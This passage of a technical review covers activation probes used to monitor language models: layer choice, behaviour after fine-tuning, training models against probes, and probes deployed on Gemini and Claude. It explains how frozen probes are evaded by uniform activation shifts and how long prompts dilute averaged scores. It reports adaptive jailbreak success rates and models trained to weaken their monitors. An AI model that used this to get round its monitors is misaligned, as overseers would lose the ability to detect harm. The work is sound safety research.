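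Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a clearer split. Each attention step consists of many parallel units called heads. In four Llama and Qwen models, the researchers used patching to find the heads that drive tasks such as giving a word's opposite. They also looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever the task was the same, whether the prompt was in English, another language or multiple-choice form. The two sets came from similar layers but hardly overlapped. Depending on the model, between zero and four heads ranked in the top 20 of both sets.

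They then added each set's activity to a prompt in which the model should answer "salty" with its opposite. Activity from ordinary English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points for the causal heads and 49 for the consistent ones. With activity from multiple-choice prompts, the consistent heads still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points, but the causal heads mainly raised that of an opening bracket, the first character of a multiple-choice answer.

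If confidence works the same way, a probe on the parts that drive behaviour could depend more on the format of its training data than a probe elsewhere. But Opiełka and colleagues measured steering, and a probe can learn to ignore a format signal that steering would pass on. Gemma 3 27B would suit a direct test, because Kumaran and colleagues have already found a location of each kind in it, the newline after the answer and the token that follows it. Training a probe at each location on trivia and testing both on another task would provide the missing comparison.

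## Fine-tuning: what happens to a probe when the model changes

So far, the questions have changed while the model stayed the same. When developers train the model further, a builder needs to know whether the frozen probe still works, whether a refitted probe would work, and whether the model's behaviour has changed.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A probe flags any reply that scores above zero. Three harmful replies score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0. Training then moves every vector by the same amount, d, so that each score becomes

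w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

If w·d is −2.5, the harmful replies now score −0.5, −1.5 and −2.0, and the harmless ones score −3.0, −3.5 and −4.5. The model is as harmful as before, but the probe flags nothing. A refitted probe would separate the replies perfectly, and so would the old probe with its threshold lowered to −2.5, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. For the same reason, the old probe's AUROC is still 1, so AUROC can't detect this kind of failure. Training can also rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless replies. The order of the scores may then change too, and the probe may need new weights.

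### Which layers change most

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the last layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions also trained to imitate example answers. One of its measures, CKA, is higher when the two models represent the same inputs as similar to each other, and 1 is a perfect match. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer.

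A high CKA doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe will work, because CKA stays the same when all the vectors shift or rotate together. Zhao and colleagues also found that the average vector moved little in most layers but a great deal in the last five.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning changed internal representations most in the last tenth of the network, in four models with up to 7 billion parameters (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). But the layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) similarly reports that weights changed most in the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlated best with improved performance.

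The effects of narrow training also vary by layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared two small models before and after training on a single subject, such as cake baking. The change in activations was easiest to translate into relevant words at the last layer, but steering with it worked best in the middle layers.

Fine-tuning therefore changes the input to a frozen probe less in the middle of a network than at the end. This suggests that a middle-layer probe would keep working longer, but none of these studies tested a monitor's probe.

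### Frozen probes on tuned models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was produced by distillation, meaning it had learned to imitate text written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1.

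The probes had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that contained the same alarming words. The table gives their AUROCs on types of prompt absent from their training data.

| Base model | Probe on the base model | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Chat: frozen | Chat: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
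| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes lost at most 0.011. Refitting helped in all eight cases, but never by more than 0.033.

The frozen probes did this well even though fine-tuning had turned the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one by 17 to 35 degrees. A turn of 30 degrees sounds large, but if nothing else changes, a frozen probe keeps cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the distance between the two classes. For bell-shaped scores with a spread of 1,

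AUROC = Φ(distance/√2)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the distance was 2 before the turn, the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better still, keeping 88 to 98 per cent of the distance when the angles predicted 82 to 86 per cent. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probe ignores.

The AUROCs do not reflect a change in how many prompts the probes flagged. Tsatsos also used OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. Yet their AUROCs on this collection changed by no more than 0.042. The scores had apparently shifted as in the invented example, but upwards. A frozen probe's threshold therefore needs to be checked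 again after every update to the model.

These probes may also have kept working after fine-tuning partly because they respond to wording. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes on the base models. Fine-tuning doesn't change the words of a prompt, so it should have less effect on a probe that relies on them. Tsatsos labelled the prompts but didn't measure how the models responded to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' behaviour changed.

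All three models in each family share the same starting weights. Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the same position in the vector can represent something different in that model. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), this typically requires new labels, though the study also tests methods that use unlabelled text.

### Truth carries over better than refusal

Probes for some properties hold up better under fine-tuning than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones. When they applied these probes to two tuned versions without retraining them, accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes trained on the tuned versions, and often slightly higher.

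Refusal was different, because the base model's direction for refusing harmful requests had little in common with the directions the researchers found in the other versions. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to 1 per cent, while removing the base model's direction from the chat model left them at 95 per cent. This experiment tested steering, not how well a frozen refusal probe would rank requests, but relying on such a probe would clearly be risky.

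This is probably because the base model refused only 21 per cent of the harmful requests, so later training had to create most of the refusal behaviour. A probe may still work after fine-tuning if it detects something the base model already represents, but will probably need refitting if it detects a behaviour that fine-tuning introduces.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour while leaving the information readable to a probe. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models had learned to refuse. For many of these questions, probes trained on the base model could predict the answers that the chat model gave when tricked into responding.

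It is unclear whether a confidence probe would still work after fine-tuning. Chat models often differ from their base models in how confident they are, and Du and colleagues tried to explain this with "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence in its next token without changing which token it ranks first. These neurons were largely the same in base and chat models, so they don't explain the difference. None of these studies applied a frozen confidence probe to a tuned model.

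### Training a model against a probe

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for changing a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines training that does. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the refusal direction. Both models readily comply with harmful requests. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

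At each step, the model writes replies to harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe scores every token of each reply. A positive score, z, means "harmful". Training then reduces

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

The 1 is a margin. If three tokens score 0.4, −0.3 and −1.2, their penalties are 1.4, 0.7 and 0, which average 0.7. The third token has no penalty because it is more than one unit inside the safe region, so training stops pushing its score lower.

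The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from their original values on ordinary instructions. It discourages the model from avoiding the penalty by losing its general abilities. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

The harmfulness probe read only layer 19, while the honesty loss combined probes from layers 20 to 35. In both cases, training could adjust small sets of added weights in every layer. The study didn't compare these locations with others, so it can't show whether they were good choices.

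The researchers either froze the probe or updated it after every step. To update it, they ran the same labelled texts through the changed model and continued fitting the probe to the new vectors. They tried single linear probes and groups of 16 non-linear probes, where a group counts a token as harmful if any of its probes flags it.

The table shows how harmful the models' replies to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AUROC of a linear probe refitted from scratch after training.

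| Trained against | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: refitted probe | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

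The models stayed harmful when the probes were frozen, even though the probe's part of the loss dropped to zero, but harmfulness fell sharply when the probes were updated. Refitted probes worked about equally well in both cases, so their AUROC is almost useless for judging whether the behaviour improved.

### How the frozen probe failed

The frozen linear probe failed much like the one in the invented example. Harmful and harmless replies remained separable, but the vectors for both moved towards the safe side until the average harmful reply crossed the fixed boundary. The loss also penalises tokens in replies to harmless prompts, so shifting all the vectors together was probably the easiest way to reduce it. The neurofeedback experiment carried a similar risk, since it also rewarded a change in a decoder's output.

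Updating the probe removes this shortcut, because a shift that affects all text also moves the labelled examples, and the probe's boundary moves with them. To keep the loss down, the model has to write replies whose vectors are more like those of harmless text.

A new threshold might fix a shift of this kind, and setting one takes far fewer labelled examples than learning new probe weights. But the builder would first have to notice the shift. If a monitor's alarms stop after an update, the model may have become safer or the monitor may have stopped working, and the builder can only find out which by checking the model's behaviour separately.

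### What the models learned to do instead

The models trained against updated probes almost never refused outright. They steered harmful requests towards something harmless, appeared to comply without giving usable instructions, or produced broken text. In one example, Llama treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about cooking and gave a recipe.

The honesty results look better. On 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it believes, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes, and 0.75, the best result, with a group of linear probes. The replies stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise. These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose which stage of training to report.

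The safety gains were also fragile, as the changed Llama models became harmful again when the researchers fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. The score of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional safety training, barely changed after the same fine-tuning.

### What a refitted probe can't tell us

The refitted probes worked at most layers throughout training. Some later layers became harder to read only when the researchers discarded the probe and trained a new one after every step. This is good evidence that the training did not erase the distinction between harmful and harmless text, but preserving that distinction is not enough for a monitor to work.

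A probe already in use keeps its old weights. By the end of training, the updated probe had turned by up to about 90 degrees from its starting direction. The angle alone is not enough to conclude that the old probe would fail, because two probes with perpendicular weights can still rank replies in a similar order if activity along both directions varies together. But the updated probe's success isn't evidence that the old one still works.

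Refitting also requires labels. The researchers used 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, which people or other models can sort by reading them. Deceptive replies are harder to label, since a lie may look just like an honest answer. A builder who could reliably label a model's lies would have less need for a probe.

The labels came from existing texts rather than from what the changed model wrote. The refitted probes therefore show that the model still distinguishes harmful text it reads, but they may not catch its own harmful replies, especially if those replies take new forms. In the harmless recipe, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it was evidently responding to the topic as well as to any real harm.

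Probe performance also depended on the test data. Refitted honesty probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of lies used in training, but only about 0.7 on the prompts that measured the model's honesty. The starting model's probe had a similar AUROC on those prompts, 0.73, so fine-tuning did little damage, but a monitor would have had trouble with them even before fine-tuning.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tools people need to check it. The results with frozen probes support this concern. The results with updated probes are evidence against an absolute ban, but they come only from short runs of 30 to 50 steps, with a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. The researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

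### Toxicity: when the training probe survives

In an earlier experiment, probes still worked after being used in training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Google's Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic online comment and read its activity at layer 20, where their probes worked best. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and the model then learned to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, the researchers also had an ordinary text classifier pick the replies.

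Before training, 23 per cent of replies were toxic. The last three columns give AUROCs after training. The held-out probes were made before training but not used in it.

| Who chose the replies | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

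Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. A simpler explanation for why the training probes survived is that the model had little opportunity to evade them. The probe chose between finished replies before training began, so the model could only learn to write different text. In the harmfulness study, by contrast, training adjusted the model directly to lower the probe's score, so it reinforced any change in the vectors that lowered the score.

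The comparison with the text classifier is less convincing. The refitted probe scored 0.77 and the old one 0.87, which suggests noise or too few toxic examples, since a refitted probe should normally do at least as well. The researchers ran each condition only once and warn that the results are noisy. AUROC also stays the same when every score shifts equally, so even 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still worked.

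Wehner and Fritz also tried a method closer to the one in the harmfulness study. They trained the model on toxic comments while penalising it for the score of a frozen probe. After training, 35 per cent of its replies were toxic, compared with 38 per cent without the penalty. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 without the penalty. Refitted probes scored 0.96 to 0.97. The model may have learned to evade the probes slightly, but the differences are small.

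### A reader that misses what a probe can find

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's internal activity. This makes it more flexible than a linear probe, since a builder could ask it what a model is hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that adapting an oracle to a changed model can make the oracle worse.

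Researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Linear probes at layers 9, 18 and 27 identified the word with more than 98 per cent accuracy, even when the conversation was about something else. However, the probes may have detected the copy instead of the word, because the researchers made only four copies for each word and used examples from the same copies in both the training and test data.

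The oracles read layer 18. The table shows how often they named the secret word when reading copies trained only to give hints.

| What the oracle was trained to read | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The first oracle is like a frozen probe and the last is like a refitted one, but here the first did much better. All the oracles did worse on copies of the model that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between them were smaller.

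The oracles still contained the information. When the copies gave hints, a linear probe on the oracle's own layer 33 could identify the secret word about 93 per cent of the time, but the oracle's output ranked the word far too low. For "leaf", the typical rank dropped from 3rd with the original oracle to 8,788th with the one trained on a "leaf" copy. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than undoing it elsewhere, which suggests that the problem arises when the oracle converts this information into an answer.

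One plausible cause is that the secret word leaves a trace in everything the copy processes, while the oracle's training questions are about other things. The oracle may then learn to ignore the trace. A refitted linear probe avoids this because it is trained on labels for the property it needs to detect.

The blind spot was specific to the word. An oracle trained on a "leaf" copy could still find "moon", even in a copy that was hiding both words. A refitted oracle could therefore do well in tests on other models' secrets and still miss the secret in the model it was meant to monitor.

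## Deployed monitors: long inputs, hostile users and cost

Google runs probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has tried them on live traffic to Claude. On a commercial model, a probe has to handle prompts far longer than its training examples, some from users trying to evade it. It also has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation. Developers have published detailed comparisons of ways to combine scores from many tokens, but much less about which layer to read.

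### One layer and a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read every token at a single layer, halfway through the model. The researchers report no comparison of layers, and they list as a limitation that they did not test their probes against ones that read every layer.

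The monitors for Gemini were trained mainly on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, although Gemini accepts about a million. The activations of many long prompts don't fit in the memory of the training chips, and including such prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

Long prompts can make a probe miss harmful requests because of pooling, the rule that combines the scores for each token into one score for the prompt. In an invented example, a probe scores harmful tokens 5 and harmless ones −1, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. If a prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens and 100 harmless tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. With 900,000 harmless tokens instead, the average falls to almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

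Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the request at any length, but it gives a long prompt more chances to set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above zero by chance, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering the probe, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt has a 59 per cent chance.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Its weights must still add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried computing the weighted average separately within every window of ten tokens and using the highest result. They selected this design for further experiments.

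| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest scores in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

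The two linear probes had the same kind of training, but the researchers pooled their scores differently afterwards. Changing the pooling method can therefore turn a probe that misses nearly every long attack into one that catches nearly all of them, though with many more false alarms. The ten-token windows avoid most of those extra false alarms. They also perform almost as well as training on long prompts, without the extra cost.

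### When the highest score misleads

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found nearly the opposite ranking. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. On their six test datasets, probes that averaged over all tokens, with or without learned weights, generally did better than those that used the highest-scoring token, the highest-scoring window or the last token.

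In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues suggest that the rules based on a few intense tokens fail because the stakes depend on the wider context. A single word can mislead even an attention probe. Their probe flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not once they removed the word "emergency".

A request for help with an attack is harmful wherever it appears in a prompt, so one short passage can be enough to classify the prompt as harmful. Whether a conversation is high-stakes, however, may depend on all of it. Builders therefore need to check that a pooling rule suits the property they want to detect before reusing it from another monitor.

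McKenzie and colleagues compared layers in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80, and found that accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, which an earlier run of the same comparison had favoured. But they chose it using held-out parts of their synthetic training data, and familiar data can hide large differences between layers, as the tests on unfamiliar tasks showed. They then compared all the pooling rules at layer 31, so the rules might rank differently at other layers.

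### What reusing activations saves

An alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the same conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 per cent to the computation. The second model has to process the text from scratch, whereas a probe reuses activations the guarded model has already computed.

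McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, where 8,192 is the length of the activation vector. A separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This comparison excludes the computation that produces the activations, which is reasonable only if the monitor reads exactly the text that the guarded model processes.

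Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of reusing the computation in a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, a linear probe and a retrained copy of the model's last layer. The copy shares all the earlier layers with the original. They appended a question about whether the prompt was harmful and trained the copied layer to answer "harmful" or "not". The guarded model stays unchanged.

The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The test set contained requests for information about biological weapons, including 2,500 that people had written to attack other classifiers. The costs in the table are illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential.

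| Monitor | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on an appended question | 3% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

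Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly work better than retraining only the last one. A classifier that retrains 16 layers branches off from the guarded model 16 layers before the end, so it should have performed better if the model had discarded important information about harmfulness in those layers.

This fits the team's early experiments, in which linear probes performed well right up to the final layer. It seems to conflict with the tests of uncertainty probes, where the last layer was useless on a new task. But those probes predicted whether an answer was correct, and had far fewer training examples. Harmfulness may be easier to detect at the end of a network than correctness, or a larger and more varied training set may compensate for a poor location.

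The retrained layer's advantage over the probes is weak evidence about location, because the layer has far more adjustable weights than a linear probe and can use attention to gather information from the whole prompt.

### A probe as the first filter

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model.

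If 1,000 out of a million conversations are high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them at that threshold and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. That would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user, but it is much less of a problem if an alarm only sends the conversation to a better monitor.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of such an arrangement as

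total cost = cost of first monitor + share passed on × cost of second monitor

If the first monitor is a probe that costs 0.1 per cent as much as the guarded model, and it passes 5 per cent of prompts to a second monitor that costs as much as the guarded model, monitoring adds 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 per cent to the guarded model's cost. In tests, the best first monitors cut the cost of monitoring by more than a factor of ten without much loss of performance.

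Combining monitors can also improve accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores nearest the middle to a language model and averaged the two scores. Doing this for 40 per cent of conversations worked as well as running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on all of them. Accuracy still improved when the language model was worse than the probe, apparently because the two made different mistakes. In the Gemini study, combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

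A few examples from real use can improve a probe more than a better design can. When McKenzie and colleagues added 32 labelled conversations from the setting where they tested the probe, its average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it exceeded 0.97, better than any language model they prompted to do the same job.

### Reading every layer

A builder can also avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a probe that joins the vectors from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list and gives each number a weight. Such a probe still takes little compute. In Gemma 3 27B, it would need about 670,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

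One test of the probes used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At a threshold that refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer. Probes that read fewer layers always did worse.

The training labels covered whole exchanges, but the probe had to give a score after every token so that it could stop a reply partway through. A harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that text as harmless. In training, the researchers therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight to the places where the scores for harm were highest. Without these two changes, many more attacks got through.

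The final system uses a linear probe to screen all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a separate classifier. Using the combined score, the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. It needed about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran one large classifier on every exchange.

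### Error rates under attack

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, but if the underlying rates were equal, 198,000 attempts would still produce one vulnerability or none about half the time. The trial is therefore better evidence that the probe cut costs without obviously weakening the system than that the probe made the system stronger.

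Google's error rates are much higher. They come from individual prompts about cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

| Share of attacks missed | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 2.41% | 42.46% |
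| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The ten-token windows solved most of the problem with long inputs but made almost no difference against hostile users. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Every probe in the table read the same layer, so we can't tell from these results whether a probe at another layer would have been harder to evade.

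An attack can also come from the model itself. Researchers have trained models to weaken their monitors, and reading several layers reduced the resulting drop in detection but did not eliminate it.

The number of hours people spend attacking a monitor may soon be a poor measure of its strength. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A monitor that has withstood human testers may still fail against such a method.

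According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic also runs monitors in production that are built on more flexible tools, which translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

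### Rounding errors at different depths

A monitor can give an ordinary user different verdicts on the same prompt, because servers don't always compute exactly the same activations. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and that order can depend on how many requests a server processes together. For example, with three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

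*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether these errors grow from layer to layer, which would make a probe near the end of the network less reliable than an early one. The tests covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, at layer 3 and at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their depth. The deeper layers were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as layer 3. At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size or number format changed a probe's accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points at any of the four depths.

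The position of the token mattered more. Khatri counted individual verdicts for probes at the final layer:

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed between runs |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.076% |
| 20th generated token, same text in both runs | 0.15% |
| 20th generated token, different text | 12.9% |

Rounding can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the reply then differs too. With a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size changed the 20th token in a quarter of replies. When the reply changes, the probe scores a different text, and choosing another layer wouldn't prevent that.

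Depth did matter in one extreme case. Gemma 3 4B produces numbers too large for another 16-bit format, so the middle and later layers had no usable values, though the prompt's activations at layer 3 were still finite. A builder should check for this failure before deployment, since it would completely disable a middle-layer probe.

These probes classified film reviews and spam, where the two classes are easy to separate. A safety monitor's classifications would probably change more often if it had many borderline cases. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the hardware, because for the two larger models Khatri changed both the type of graphics processor and the number format.

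### Separating location from everything else

The Gemini comparisons are good evidence about pooling because the layer and most of the training data stayed the same. They are less useful for comparing linear probes with attention probes, because some of the linear probes' weakness may come from how Kramár and colleagues trained them. On a separate group of public datasets, their linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with logistic regression, which is also linear. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes.

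The comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closest to isolating the effect of location because it varied the number of layers, but each extra layer also gives the probe more numbers to combine. The improvement could come from having more inputs, from including a particular layer, or from seeing how the activity changes between layers. Comparing equal-sized sets of layers from different depths would help distinguish these explanations. Repeating the comparison with attackers who can adapt to each probe would also help, because the 7,000 exchanges came from earlier attacks on other systems.

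Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried to control more of these choices. They combined two ways of fitting a probe with three pooling rules in Llama-3.1-8B, and tested the probes on deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. Both the best layer and the best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data. The best layer for steering could also be well before the best layer for detection, as Kumaran and colleagues had found for confidence in Gemma.

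Even this design doesn't isolate the effect of location. Bajwa and Poesio chose a detection layer for each behaviour and then compared the probes at that layer, so they couldn't tell whether a different layer would favour a different pooling rule. Each behaviour also had its own dataset and its own rule for which tokens to read. For high-stakes situations, they left out the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns. These tokens made up 53 per cent of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so including them had diluted the average. The same dilution could make a layer look worse than it is.
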